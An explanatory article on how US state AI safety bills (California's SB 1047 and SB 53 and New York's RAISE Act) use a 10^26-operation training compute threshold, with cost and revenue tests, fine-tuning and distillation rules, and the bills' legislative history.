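# Training compute thresholds in US state AI bills: SB 1047, SB 53 and the RAISE Act

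## What training compute is and where the 10^26 line came from

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model. California and New York both use it to help decide which AI developers their safety laws bind, and both set the threshold at 10^26 operations, a one followed by 26 zeros. Only developers that train a general-purpose model above the threshold take on duties such as publishing safety information and reporting serious incidents.

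Three state bills use the 10^26 figure. California's governor vetoed the first, SB 1047, in 2024. California's SB 53 became law in 2025, as did New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act), which the state amended in 2026. The figure had appeared earlier in a federal executive order, and before that as an example in the appendix of a research paper.

### The training run and its arithmetic

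A language model consists largely of parameters, numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. During a training run, the developer feeds the model text split into tokens (words or fragments of words), and the model predicts each token from the ones before it. Software measures how far off each prediction was and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error. After trillions of tokens, the predictions are good enough that the model can write, translate or program.

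Training an AI model takes an enormous number of multiplications and additions. Each one is a floating-point operation, or FLOP, named after the format in which computers store numbers with a fractional part. *What Are Frontier AI Models?* (Sexton, 2026) compares compute to the number of times the beads move on an abacus.

Developers don't need to count the beads one by one. The standard estimate is:

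training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

*How Well Do Large-Scale Chemical Language Models Transfer to Downstream Tasks?* (2026) traces this rule to a 2020 paper by Jared Kaplan and colleagues. *ScAn-Bench* (2026) explains the rule's factor of six. The "forward pass", which makes a prediction, takes about two operations per parameter for each token. The "backward pass", which works out how to correct the parameters, takes about four, bringing the total to about six.

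Training a model with 1 trillion parameters on 17 trillion tokens of text would take 6 × 10^12 × (1.7 × 10^13) = 1.02 × 10^26 operations, just over the threshold. With 16 trillion tokens, the same model would fall just under it, at 9.6 × 10^25. Small models fall far below the threshold. *UberWeb* (2026) applies the formula to Qwen3-8B, which has 8 billion parameters and was trained on 36 trillion tokens, and gets 1.7 × 10^24, roughly a sixtieth of the threshold.

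A "mixture of experts" model uses only some of its parameters for each token, and *UberWeb* counts only those active parameters. If the trillion-parameter model above used 50 billion parameters per token, its training would take about 5.1 × 10^24 operations, a twentieth of the first result. A model's total parameter count is therefore not enough to determine whether its training exceeds 10^26 operations.

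A developer can also estimate training compute from the hardware, by tracking how many chips ran, for how long and how fast. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) noted that no standard method for measuring it existed. They thought the exact method mattered little, because the compute used to train leading models was growing about fourfold a year. The European Commission (2025), in guidelines on the EU's AI law, accepts any estimate accurate to within 30 percent. At fourfold growth, the compute behind leading models increases by 30 percent in a little over two months, so Heim and Koessler are probably right about the industry as a whole. The method may still matter for a single model near the threshold, such as the worked example above, which exceeds it by 2 percent.

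### FLOP and FLOP per second

A FLOP count is a quantity, like kilometres driven, while FLOP per second is a speed, like kilometres per hour. People often write the speed as "FLOPS", which looks like a plural. Heim and Koessler illustrate the difference with Nvidia's A100 chip, which is rated at 312 trillion operations per second and would perform about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week at that speed. Reaching 10^26 would take about 530,000 of these chips for a week, or 10,000 of them for about a year. Real runs take longer because chips rarely sustain their rated speed.

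Inside Global Tech, a blog of the law firm Covington, also mixed up the units, describing SB 1047's threshold as 10^26 "floating-point operations per second". Taken literally, that threshold would have covered nobody, because reaching it would require more than 300 billion A100s running at once.

The slip is understandable, because the legal texts use both units. The 2023 executive order set thresholds of 10^26 operations for models and 10^20 operations per second for computing clusters. SB 1047 included both thresholds in June 2024, according to the bill analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 1047* (2024). A cluster running at 10^20 operations per second would take a million seconds, or about eleven and a half days, to perform 10^26 operations.

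### Why lawmakers count operations

Lawmakers worry about what a model can do, such as help someone build a biological weapon. Regulating models by their capabilities would make more sense if those capabilities could be known in time, but developers often discover them only after training a model, or even after releasing it, according to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025). *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung et al., 2023) found no rigorous method for predicting whether a planned model would be dangerous.

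By contrast, a company can estimate a model's training compute before training starts. It works out the cost before committing tens of thousands of chips to one training run, and it can calculate the number of operations from the planned number of parameters and tokens. A rule based on compute can therefore apply during training, when someone could already steal the unfinished model. Heim and Koessler add that cloud companies can check a customer's compute use without seeing its data or the model's design.

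Compute also costs money, so a threshold can spare small developers. Heim and Koessler estimated that 10^26 operations would cost about $70 million and 10^25 about $7 million. They assumed a rental price of $1.80 an hour for Nvidia's H100 chip, which they called optimistic, and left out salaries and earlier experiments. *Frontier AI Regulation* had estimated nearly $100 million or more for 10^26. SB 1047 had a separate $100 million cost test alongside the operation count. By the figures that Heim and Koessler cite, the computation that a dollar buys on machine-learning chips doubles about every 2.1 years, so a fixed threshold protects small developers less over time as smaller companies become able to afford that many operations.

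The link between compute and capability matters most and is the most disputed. Researchers have found "scaling laws" in which a model's loss, or prediction error, falls in a regular way as training compute rises. Lower loss tends to bring better performance on practical tasks, and a more capable model can do more harm in the wrong hands. Heim and Koessler concede that none of these three links between compute and risk is tight, and they call training compute a "very crude proxy" for risk. They think it should serve only as a first filter to pick out the models that a developer must report and test, and that the test results should then determine which safeguards each model needs.

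*Data-Centric AI Governance* (2024) calls the 10^26 threshold arbitrary and argues that smaller models, with less compute and data, can also set the frontier of what AI can do. Even *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025), which sets out to protect such thresholds, says that laws rely on them mainly because they offer an easy, if imperfect, way to spot potentially dangerous systems in advance.

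### The executive order of October 2023

*Frontier AI Regulation*, published in July 2023, includes an appendix on how a law might define the models that deserve special scrutiny. One simple option is to cover any foundation model (a model trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks) trained with more than a set amount of compute, "for example" 10^26 FLOP. Anderljung and his co-authors made no definite recommendation. They also warned that better algorithms would get more capability from the same number of operations each year, so models below a fixed threshold would become more likely to be dangerous.

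On 30 October 2023, President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on AI, which included the same number. *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2023) describes 10^26 as a threshold that researchers had suggested and the order then used. How the drafters settled on it is less clear. The section that sets the figure doesn't explain it, and Maldonado, in *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, sees no strong technical basis for it.

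The order's text in the Federal Register (2023) shows a reporting regime and not a licensing one. It gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to require reports from companies that were developing, or showed an intent to develop, powerful "dual-use foundation models". They had to tell the government about:

- ongoing or planned training, and how they protected it against theft and sabotage;
- who owned and held the finished parameters, and how they secured them;
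- the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model do harm, and any steps taken in response.

The order did not require companies to run those tests. Heim and Koessler expected the reporting duty to lead companies to run them anyway, since a company with no results to report would look irresponsible. The order also required the Secretary to propose rules under which American cloud companies would report foreign customers who trained large models on their machines, with the same 10^26 threshold.

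The Secretary was to define the technical conditions for reporting and update them regularly, and the 10^26 threshold applied only "until such technical conditions are defined". For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, the interim threshold was a thousand times lower, at 10^23.

No model on the market had crossed 10^26 when Biden signed the order. *Data-Centric AI Governance* cites an estimate of 2.2 × 10^25 for GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, less than a quarter of the threshold. As late as July 2024, Heim and Koessler knew of no model officially reported to exceed it. They thought the order deliberately targeted the next generation of models, whose abilities were the hardest to predict.

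According to Maldonado, the first model to pass the 10^26 line was Grok 3, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in February 2025. President Donald Trump had already revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, through the White House's *Executive Order 14148* (2025). Therefore, no model available to the public exceeded the federal threshold during the fifteen months it was in force, although the duty to report training plans could apply to a company well before it released a model.

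SB 1047 copied the order's phrase "integer or floating-point operations", which also covers arithmetic on whole numbers. The same words appear in the amended version of New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, although the order is no longer in force.

### Europe's lower line

The European Union's AI Act sets its threshold at 10^25, ten times lower. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) cites April 2025 estimates that about 30 publicly available models were above 10^25 and two were above 10^26.

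Crossing the European line also has a different legal effect. The Act presumes that a model above 10^25 matches or exceeds the most advanced models, and so poses "systemic risk", according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. Its provider must evaluate the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents, keep the model secure, and notify the Commission within two weeks. In that notification, the provider can contest the presumption by arguing that the model is less capable than the best ones or poses no systemic risk for some other reason. The extra duties apply from the moment the model meets the threshold. If the Commission accepts the argument, they end when it informs the provider.

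The Commission can also designate a model below 10^25 if its capabilities or impact equal those of the most advanced models, and it must adjust the threshold when technology makes that necessary. California and New York have neither option. Their laws define a foundation model as a "frontier model" solely by whether its training compute exceeds 10^26 operations, regardless of its capabilities. Both states limit the rule's effect by applying the heaviest duties only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

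Under the European Commission's guidelines, all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities generally counts, including fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model on additional data. If a developer uses a model to generate 100 private training examples and keeps the best ten, the compute behind all 100 counts. Safety testing and failed experiments do not count. In distillation, where a developer trains a smaller model on the outputs of a larger "parent" model, the compute that went into the parent does not count either. Heim and Koessler had recommended a much simpler method, counting only the main training run. They wrote in 2024 that fine-tuning usually added about 1 percent to the compute, and that many companies fine-tune the same model repeatedly, so each would have to redo the calculation.

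### Dates of the three bills

The SB 53 dates come from the law firm Alston & Bird, and the RAISE Act dates come from *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* by the law firm Wiley.

- February 2024: State Senator Scott Wiener introduces SB 1047 in California.
- 29 September 2024: Governor Gavin Newsom vetoes SB 1047.
- 29 September 2025: Newsom signs SB 53, which takes effect on 1 January 2026.
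- 19 December 2025: New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signs the RAISE Act, which the legislature had passed in June.
- 27 March 2026: Hochul signs a chapter amendment to the RAISE Act, a bill that changes a newly signed law on terms the governor and legislature agreed at signing.
- 1 January 2027: the amended RAISE Act takes effect.

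## SB 1047's "covered model": compute, cost and fine-tuning

SB 1047 would have regulated developers of "covered models", so the dispute over the bill's reach was largely about how to define that term. LegiScan's *Bill Texts* lists twelve versions of the bill between February and September 2024. In that time, the legislature dropped a test of expected performance, added a test of cost, and three times rewrote the rule on who is responsible for a model that someone else has modified.

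### Similar performance, February to May 2024

The bill that Senator Wiener introduced on 7 February covered a model if its training took more than 10^26 operations or if it performed about as well as a state-of-the-art foundation model, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2024). Because of the second test, a developer could not avoid the bill just by using a more efficient training method to stay under the compute threshold.

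Defining "similar" proved awkward. The bill's first version also covered models that fell short on a particular benchmark (a standard test of ability) but had "otherwise similar general capability". The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, called this condition "largely unintelligible" because the bill defined none of its terms. By 20 March, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), the criterion was whether a model could reasonably be expected to perform similarly on commonly used benchmarks. According to a footnote, the words "in 2024" had stayed in the definition by mistake and Wiener had agreed to remove them.

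In the 16 April version of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), the performance test now compared a model with one trained on more than 10^26 operations *in 2024*, which kept the standard fixed. Suppose that such a model scored 80 on some benchmark, and that by 2027 better methods reached 80 with only 10^25 operations. The 2027 model would have counted as a covered model. The bill's reach would therefore have grown as methods improved, without new legislation.

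In *California's Bill to Regulate Frontier AI Models Undercuts More Sensible Federal Efforts*, the think tank ITIF's main complaint was about an exemption from the duties. A developer could claim it by certifying, before training and under penalty of perjury, that its model would not be dangerous, for instance because it would perform worse than a model already considered safe. ITIF objected that nobody can reliably predict a model's performance before training it. This objection applies equally to the performance test. Because the duties began before training, a developer planning a run of 6 × 10^25 operations would have had to guess whether the result would match a 10^26 model, although it could have calculated the number of operations in advance.

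The April amendments made the certification optional. The California Chamber of Commerce still called it a catch-22 in June, and the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection agreed that it was confusing to ask for an assessment of a model that did not yet exist. The committee's amendments removed the exemption, so the duties would apply to every covered model. *Thoughts on SB 1047*, a post on the forum LessWrong, criticises that change for making the bill more costly without making anyone safer.

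### The $100 million cost test

The Senate passed the bill on 21 May, by 32 votes to 1. Wiener narrowed it in the Assembly two weeks later. The California Legislature's text of 5 June removed the performance test and added a cost condition. A model had to be trained with more than 10^26 operations, and that compute had to cost more than $100 million at average market prices for cloud computing, as reasonably estimated by the developer. A later amendment based the estimate on prices at the start of training, so that developers would know before committing to a training run whether the bill would cover the model.

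Supporters wanted to exempt start-ups and academics permanently. The law firm Orrick (2024) told clients in July that the bill was unlikely to affect most businesses, but that yearly revisions of the definition might widen its reach. The $100 million cost minimum guarded against this because only the legislature could change it, whereas a state agency could change the operation count from 2027. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that supported the bill, stressed in its *SB 1047 Media Advisory* (2024) that the minimum would always remain, adjusted for inflation.

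Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI who supported the bill, thought it gave up too much for that reassurance. His *SB 1047 Is Weakened* called the bill "severely weakened" because an "or" in the definition had become an "and". The old definition would have covered more models as AI progressed, while the new one would cover fewer as prices fell. He cited a rough estimate by Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, that 10^26 operations cost about $70 million, or $110 million on rented A100 chips. Mowshowitz expected the market price to drop below $100 million within the year, after which the operation count would hardly matter.

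An illustration with round numbers shows how this works. Take a chip that sustains 4 × 10^14 operations per second:

10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^14) = 2.5 × 10^11 seconds ≈ 69 million chip-hours

At $2 per chip-hour, the run costs about $139 million and the model is covered. Below about $1.44 per chip-hour, the same run costs less than $100 million and the model is not covered, so the cost threshold determines coverage at those prices.

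| Price per chip-hour | Cost of 10^26 operations | Training compute a model must exceed to be covered |
|---|---|---|
| $2.00 | $139 million | 10^26 |
| $1.44 | $100 million | 10^26 |
| $1.00 | $69 million | 1.4 × 10^26 |
| $0.50 | $35 million | 2.9 × 10^26 |

If the computation a dollar buys doubles every 2.1 years, the rate Heim and Koessler cite, the price falls from $2 to $1.44 in about a year. Five years after the start, a model would need roughly 3.8 × 10^26 operations to count as a covered model. The inflation adjustment would raise that number slightly.

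The bill also left unclear which price to use in the cost test, since it referred to cloud compute in general and named no chip. By Clark's figures, a training run of 10^26 operations would be covered at the A100 price but exempt at the lower price.

A LessWrong commenter on *SB 1047 Is Weakened* preferred "mildly weakened", because the bill still covered Microsoft, Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, where dangerous capabilities would probably appear first. The commenter accepted that the approach would eventually fail, once a model costing less than $100 million could be dangerous. Mowshowitz, who wrote the post, expected the largest developers to spend far more than that and conceded that the practical loss might be small. The disagreement is mostly about how long the law had to last. The cost test weakened the bill very little as a rule for 2025, but the bill had no expiry date.

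### Who answers for a modified model

Many companies fine-tune someone else's model by training it further, so the bill also had to settle when the result became a new model with a new responsible developer.

The April text of SB 1047 defined any copy of a model, modified or not, as a "derivative model" and placed most of the duties on the developer of the original. Only an "entirely independently trained" model was excluded from this definition. The maker of a freely downloadable model would therefore have kept those duties even if another company spent more on retraining the model than the maker had spent on building it. The Assembly committee also found a loophole that let a developer copy its own model onto different machines and claim that the copy was an exempt derivative.

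On 5 June the bill gained a proportional rule, under which a model stopped being a derivative once someone had fine-tuned it with more than 25 percent of the original training compute. Mowshowitz, who was very unhappy with the cost test, called this "the big fix". To apply the rule, a company had to know how much compute the original developer had used, so the bill required developers who allowed fine-tuning to pass on enough information to work that out.

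The committee's amendments later that month replaced the percentage with a fixed number, 3 × 10^25 operations. That is 30 percent of the original compute for a model at the 10^26 threshold, close to the old rule, but only 3 percent for a model trained with 10^27 operations, so responsibility for the larger model would have passed to the fine-tuner much sooner.

The last change came in August. Calvin described it in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, written for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors. Anyone who spent less than $10 million on fine-tuning a covered model would not count as a developer and would have no obligations, and no agency could change that sum. Users of open models were worried because they often can't tell how much a model was fine-tuned before they downloaded it. Calvin explained that only the compute they used themselves would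 count towards the threshold.

Using the numbers from the illustration above, 3 × 10^25 operations take about 21 million chip-hours, or $42 million at $2 an hour. At that price, the $10 million floor would have had no effect. It would have mattered only if the price of a chip-hour fell below about 48 cents or the agency lowered the operation count.

Mowshowitz writes in *Guide to SB 1047* that the bill is meant to make a fine-tuner who exceeds both fine-tuning thresholds responsible for the new model. Otherwise, the original developer remains responsible.

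The Assembly committee doubted that any original developer could bear that responsibility, which meant vouching for its model against every modification below the fine-tuning threshold. The committee's analysis of 18 June cites leaked specifications, which it thought roughly right, according to which OpenAI trained GPT-4 on 13 trillion tokens. It also cites OpenAI's statement that a model's behaviour begins to change after fine-tuning on 50 to 100 examples, which the committee put at roughly 200,000 tokens. That is one 65-millionth of GPT-4's training data. Since compute rises in proportion to tokens, the same fraction of a 10^26 run is about 1.5 × 10^18 operations, or about one 20-millionth of the fine-tuning threshold.

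A change in behaviour can be as harmless as a change of tone, so the comparison doesn't show that 200,000 tokens can teach a safe model to design a weapon. But a fine-tuner may only need to stop a model from refusing dangerous requests, and the bill listed the removal of safeguards among the modifications a developer had to consider. The committee's remedy was to let regulators revise the fine-tuning threshold as evidence came in.

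### A gap in the enrolled text

The August amendment seems to have mistakenly included the $10 million condition in one of two definitions. In the final version, which the California Legislature sent to the governor, the condition makes sense in the definition of a covered model. A fine-tuned model becomes a new covered model only if the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. But the condition also appears in the definition of a "covered model derivative", the category for modified copies that remain the original developer's concern. A fine-tuned copy fits that definition if the fine-tuning took *no more* than 3 × 10^25 operations and cost *more* than $10 million.

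Read literally, the two definitions sort fine-tuned models like this:

| Fine-tuning compute | Cost above $10 million | Cost of $10 million or less |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 × 10^25 operations | New covered model; the fine-tuner is responsible | Neither a covered model nor a derivative |
| Less than 3 × 10^25 operations | Derivative; the original developer is responsible | Neither a covered model nor a derivative |

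Nearly all real fine-tuning falls in the bottom right cell. The June version had no such gap, because it counted any copy fine-tuned with less than 3 × 10^25 operations as a derivative, whatever the cost. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Legislature Passes Bills Regulating AI* (2024) repeats the odd condition without comment. But the *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* describes a derivative simply as a copy or modified version of a covered model, which is surely what the drafters meant.

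Other clauses would have narrowed the gap. A copy combined with other software would have counted as a derivative regardless of cost, and many fine-tuned models are built into apps. Developers would also have had to test for the risks of later modifications, including fine-tuning, before releasing the original model. But a developer sued over a cheaply modified copy could have relied on the bill's literal wording. The bill was vetoed, so no court had to decide whether that defence worked.

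### Open models and start-ups

Mowshowitz writes in *Why Is Everyone Suddenly Furious About AI Regulation?* that the bill got little attention until a wave of objections spread on Twitter and Substack. Much of the anger came from people who build or use open models, whose parameters anyone can download and alter. Rob Sherman, a vice president at Meta, wrote to lawmakers that the bill would "jeopardize open-source models relied on by startups and small businesses", as the European Audiovisual Observatory reported.

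Meta's position follows from the fine-tuning rule, because a company that publishes a model's parameters can't take them back or monitor how people use them, yet it would have been responsible for most modifications. The California Chamber of Commerce, writing for a coalition of trade associations, objected to liability for uses that a developer could neither foresee nor block, and said that the bill made AI business "too risky in California". The Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, warned that the bill would steer newcomers towards building on incumbents' models, which would bring lighter duties than training new ones, and so leave fewer independent models.

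Wiener and the sponsors replied partly by amending the bill and partly by pointing to its thresholds. Critics had feared that open models would need a built-in kill switch, so the amended text limited the shutdown requirement to copies under the developer's control. In August, "reasonable care", the ordinary standard in negligence law, replaced "reasonable assurance" of safety, and developers became liable only for harm that their model caused or "materially enabled". Calvin explained that the original developer would not be liable if a criminal could just as easily have built the dangerous model from scratch. The sponsors' explainer *What does SB 1047 do and why is it needed?* says that the vast majority of start-ups would have few or no new duties.

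This last reply is correct but doesn't address Meta's point. A start-up that never spends anywhere near $100 million can still depend on a model from a company that does, and would lose out if that company stopped publishing its models. The Chamber of Progress's argument is weaker after June, because a newcomer training its own model had no duties unless the training compute cost more than $100 million. According to the Future of Life Institute, no model available in August 2024 reached the threshold, so the bill threatened no open model that start-ups were already using. The dispute was about whether Meta and others would publish the next, larger generation of models, which neither side could know.

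### The veto

The Assembly passed the final text by 48 votes to 16 on 28 August, and the Senate agreed to it the next day by 30 to 9, according to FastDemocracy. Governor Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. The law firm Foley & Lardner (2024) highlighted his concerns about which models the bill covered.

Newsom starts from the premise that a model's size does not determine how dangerous it is. On his view, a model's cost and the number of operations used to train it describe how a developer made it, while the state should care about what harm it can do. The sponsors had already answered, while the bill was still in the legislature, that the thresholds only decided who had to run safety tests. A developer could release a covered model, even as an open model, if it tested the model and reasonably concluded that it lacked highly hazardous capabilities. On that view, the developer of a large, harmless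 model would have faced only some paperwork, testing and an annual audit. Newsom could fairly reply that these are real burdens when the model turns out to be harmless.

He also argued that smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous as the ones the bill covered, so the public would feel safer than it was. The sponsors could point to the agency's power to lower the compute threshold from 2027, but this is only partly convincing because the agency could not change the $100 million cost threshold. A cheap but dangerous model would have stayed outside the bill until the legislature acted, as the Assembly committee had acknowledged in June. The original performance test would have covered smaller models that performed as well on general benchmarks as a 2024 model trained with 10^26 operations. It would probably have missed a narrow model, such as one for designing proteins, because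 such a model might do badly on those benchmarks. The June amendment that reassured start-ups had therefore made the bill more vulnerable to this objection.

Finally, Newsom objected that the bill ignored how people use a system. The Longterm Wiki, an online reference site, summarises the problem as small models in high-risk settings going unregulated while large models in harmless settings face too much regulation. The Chamber of Commerce had similarly argued for regulating high-risk applications and leaving the technology alone. The setting largely determines the harm when a model screens job applicants or assists doctors, but SB 1047 addressed different harms: weapons causing mass casualties, cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and autonomous conduct by a model that would be a serious crime if a person did it. The sponsors placed the duties on the developer, before release, because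 a general-purpose model sold as a writing assistant can also answer questions about pathogens, and its developer can't tell in advance which customers will ask them.

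## "Frontier model" and "large developer" in SB 53 and the RAISE Act

SB 1047's thresholds were based only on how many operations a model's training took and what those operations cost. SB 53 and the RAISE Act also set thresholds based on the developer's finances. Under California's SB 53, the heaviest duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. New York's RAISE Act first defined large developers by their total spending on compute, but now uses the same revenue threshold as SB 53.

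### Advice after the veto

When Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he asked a group of academics and policy experts how California should regulate frontier AI. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer, et al., 2025), which they published in June 2025, describes four things that a threshold could measure: the developer's size, the resources used to build a model (including training compute), the model's results on risk tests, and its impact, such as how many people use it.

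They advise lawmakers to start from the purpose of a rule and then consider the practical questions of how early a developer can know the result, how hard it is to measure, and whether outsiders can check it. Training compute does fairly well on all three counts. Risk tests fit the purpose of a safety law better, but their results come late, and experts haven't agreed on which tests to trust.

Even so, they concluded that compute thresholds "should not be used alone". Better algorithms can produce equally capable models with less compute, and training compute does not measure how widely people use a model. Like Heim and Koessler, Bommasani and colleagues would use compute only as a first filter.

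They were also wary of general measures of company size. Small companies can build influential and potentially risky models, as the Chinese company DeepSeek had shown, and a size test might cover large companies from other industries that are only trying out AI. But they accepted that a revenue or headcount test may suit a law meant to protect start-ups.

### SB 53 from July to September 2025

Senator Wiener's 8 July draft of SB 53 still relied on compute alone, defining a "large developer" as anyone who had trained, or started to train, a foundation model with more than 10^26 operations. It included a finding that this threshold captured only developers "spending hundreds of millions of dollars". That was doubtful even then, since Heim and Koessler had put the cost of 10^26 operations at about $70 million. The enacted law omits the finding.

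On 16 July, Wiener agreed that to count as a large developer, a company would also need annual gross revenue above $100 million, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis written for that day's hearing. The committee cited the California report's doubts about compute and wanted to spare smaller start-ups. It took the figure from Anthropic, which had used it nine days earlier in a proposal for transparency rules. The report had envisaged a compute filter followed by a closer look at risk, but the committee added a revenue test instead.

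The amendments of 5 September raised the revenue figure to $500 million and created two tiers of developer. A *frontier developer* is a person who has trained a frontier model or started to train one. A *large frontier developer* is a frontier developer that, with its affiliates, had gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. The committee's September analysis, also titled *SB 53* (2025), attributes these and other changes to "opposition concerns" but does not name anyone who asked for the $500 million figure.

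The September version reduced the duties of some companies and increased those of others. Under the July amendments, a lab with a model above 10^26 operations would have had the full duties if its revenue was $200 million and none if it was $50 million. In both cases, it now has only the lighter duties. The September version also limited a large developer's duties to models above 10^26 operations. The July amendments had extended them to its smaller foundation models, unless the developer explained why those models posed no material risk of catastrophe.

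Every frontier developer must publish a short report with each new frontier model, covering details such as its release date, languages and intended uses. It must also tell the state about critical safety incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. A large frontier developer must also publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, publish summaries of its risk assessments, and regularly send the state a summary of the risks from using its models internally. The fine of up to $1 million per violation applies only to large frontier developers, so the state has little power to enforce the reporting duties of other frontier developers.

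Three trade associations (the California Chamber of Commerce, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and TechNet) objected to the revenue test itself. In a joint letter that the committee reprints, they argued that the bill should "focus on model risk, not developer size", and quoted the California report on DeepSeek. Anthropic, which supported the bill, thought smaller companies were less likely to develop powerful models and wanted to spare them the burden.

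DeepSeek is a weak example for the associations, because a small company that matched the best models with far fewer than 10^26 operations would be exempt under the compute test, whatever its revenue. Dropping the revenue test would change the duties only of companies that can pay for 10^26 operations but earn $500 million or less, and those companies already have the lighter duties. Combining revenue with compute also mostly resolves the report's other worry, about giants experimenting with AI, because the law doesn't cover a supermarket chain until it trains a frontier model. The legislature did concede part of the associations' point. One of SB 53's findings, in the text published as AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), is that smaller companies' models may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and require another law.

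A revenue test also excludes money from investors, so a lab that raised $2 billion and sold nothing last year is in the lower tier, however much it spends on training. A parent company's revenue does count, which puts a tiny lab owned by a large technology company in the upper tier.

### Counting later training

The operations that count towards SB 53's threshold include those used in the original training run and in "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications" that the developer makes to an earlier foundation model. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks, and training reinforces the behavior that earned good scores.

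Suppose that a developer trains a model with 6 × 10^25 operations and then releases three updates, each of which adds 1.5 × 10^25:

6 × 10^25 + 3 × (1.5 × 10^25) = 1.05 × 10^26

The third update makes it a frontier model, although no single run came close to the threshold. Under Heim and Koessler's simpler method, which counts only the main run, the model would have stayed at 6 × 10^25. Developers would find it harder to avoid the California rule by splitting up the training, but they have to keep a running total of the compute they use.

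The definition doesn't mention compute used to generate training data with another model, or compute used in failed experiments. The European Commission's guidelines cover both. In California, a developer near the threshold has to decide for itself what counts as part of a "training run".

If a start-up downloads a model trained with 1.2 × 10^26 operations and fine-tunes it with a thousandth as many, the total is above the threshold, so the result looks like a frontier model. But a frontier developer must be a person who "has used, or intends to use" computing power above the threshold to train the model. The start-up used 1.2 × 10^23 operations, so on the natural reading it has no duties. A stricter reading is possible because the definition of a frontier developer refers back to the rule that adds the original run to the total, but the words "the person has used" count heavily against it.

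SB 53 lacks SB 1047's elaborate rules about when responsibility passed from the original developer to a fine-tuner. The trade associations wanted a clause ending a developer's duties once an unaffiliated company has substantially modified its model, but the legislature did not put one in the definitions. The start-up's version may therefore be a frontier model with no clear frontier developer.

### The RAISE Act as signed

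New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, while SB 53 was still changing. The version that Governor Hochul signed in December, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), resembles SB 1047 more than SB 53. It has two routes to becoming a frontier model:

- Training takes more than 10^26 operations and the compute costs more than $100 million.
- A developer makes the model by "knowledge distillation" from a model of the kind just described, and the compute costs more than $5 million.

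The duties apply to a "large developer", a person who has trained at least one frontier model and has spent more than $100 million in total on compute for frontier models. The signed act has no revenue test and no lower tier.

Nothing in the bill explains why it covers distillation, but the reason isn't hard to find. Distillation can give a smaller model similar abilities to its parent's with far less computation, so a rule that counts only the smaller model's own operations would miss it. With the prices used earlier for SB 1047 (a chip that sustains 4 × 10^14 operations per second and rents for $2 an hour), $5 million buys 2.5 million chip-hours:

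2.5 × 10^6 hours × 3,600 seconds × 4 × 10^14 = 3.6 × 10^24 operations

That is enough to train a model with 100 billion parameters on 6 trillion tokens. The distillation clause therefore covered models trained with about one twenty-eighth of the compute in the main threshold.

The clause reached few developers, however. If a start-up spends $6 million distilling a frontier model, its product is a frontier model under the act, but the start-up has no duties until it has spent $100 million and become a large developer. That would take 17 such models. Anyone who trains a frontier model from scratch passes $100 million with that model alone. In practice, the clause mainly affected smaller models that large developers distilled from their own larger ones.

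The placement of the $5 million floor also mattered more to large developers than to small ones. In the bill the New York State Senate printed in March 2025, the floor was part of the definition of a large developer, and a distilled model counted as a frontier model however little it cost. A large developer would therefore have needed a safety protocol for even its cheapest distilled model. The final version moved the floor into the definition of a frontier model, which exempted distilled models that fell below it.

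A commenter on the LessWrong post *RTFB the RAISE Act* thought the floor was very important for a different company, a hedge fund that had spent $100 million on specialised models. The fund was probably not covered anyway, because only spending on *frontier* models counted towards the $100 million threshold.

The clause would also have been hard to apply. It covered "any supervised learning technique" that uses a larger model to train a smaller one with "similar or equivalent capabilities". The word "similar" had already caused trouble in SB 1047's early performance test. Supervised learning means training on examples with known answers, so the clause might not have covered a developer that used a large model only to score a smaller one's attempts, as in reinforcement learning. An outside company would have needed to know whether the larger model had passed the thresholds of 10^26 operations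 and $100 million, and that model's developer might keep this secret.

The cost calculation also had a weakness. The March bill counted the compute "used in training a model", while the signed act counted only "the final training run". The drafters probably wanted to leave out experiments and abandoned attempts. But developers often train a model in stages, and a developer that finished with a short round of reinforcement learning could argue that this round was the final run. The signed act had no rule like California's on adding up later training.

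### The governor's changes

Hochul signed the act on condition that the legislature would change it. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, she had reportedly threatened to replace the whole text with California's law or veto the bill. Assemblymember Alex Bores, the bill's sponsor, negotiated a compromise that used much of the California text and kept several New York provisions. In her signing memorandum, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), Hochul complained that the original imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity".

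The chapter amendment, introduced as companion bills S8828 and A9449, became law on 27 March 2026. The signed act was due to take effect 90 days after signing, around 19 March, so New York's original definitions seem to have been in force for about a week. The amendment moved the effective date to January 2027.

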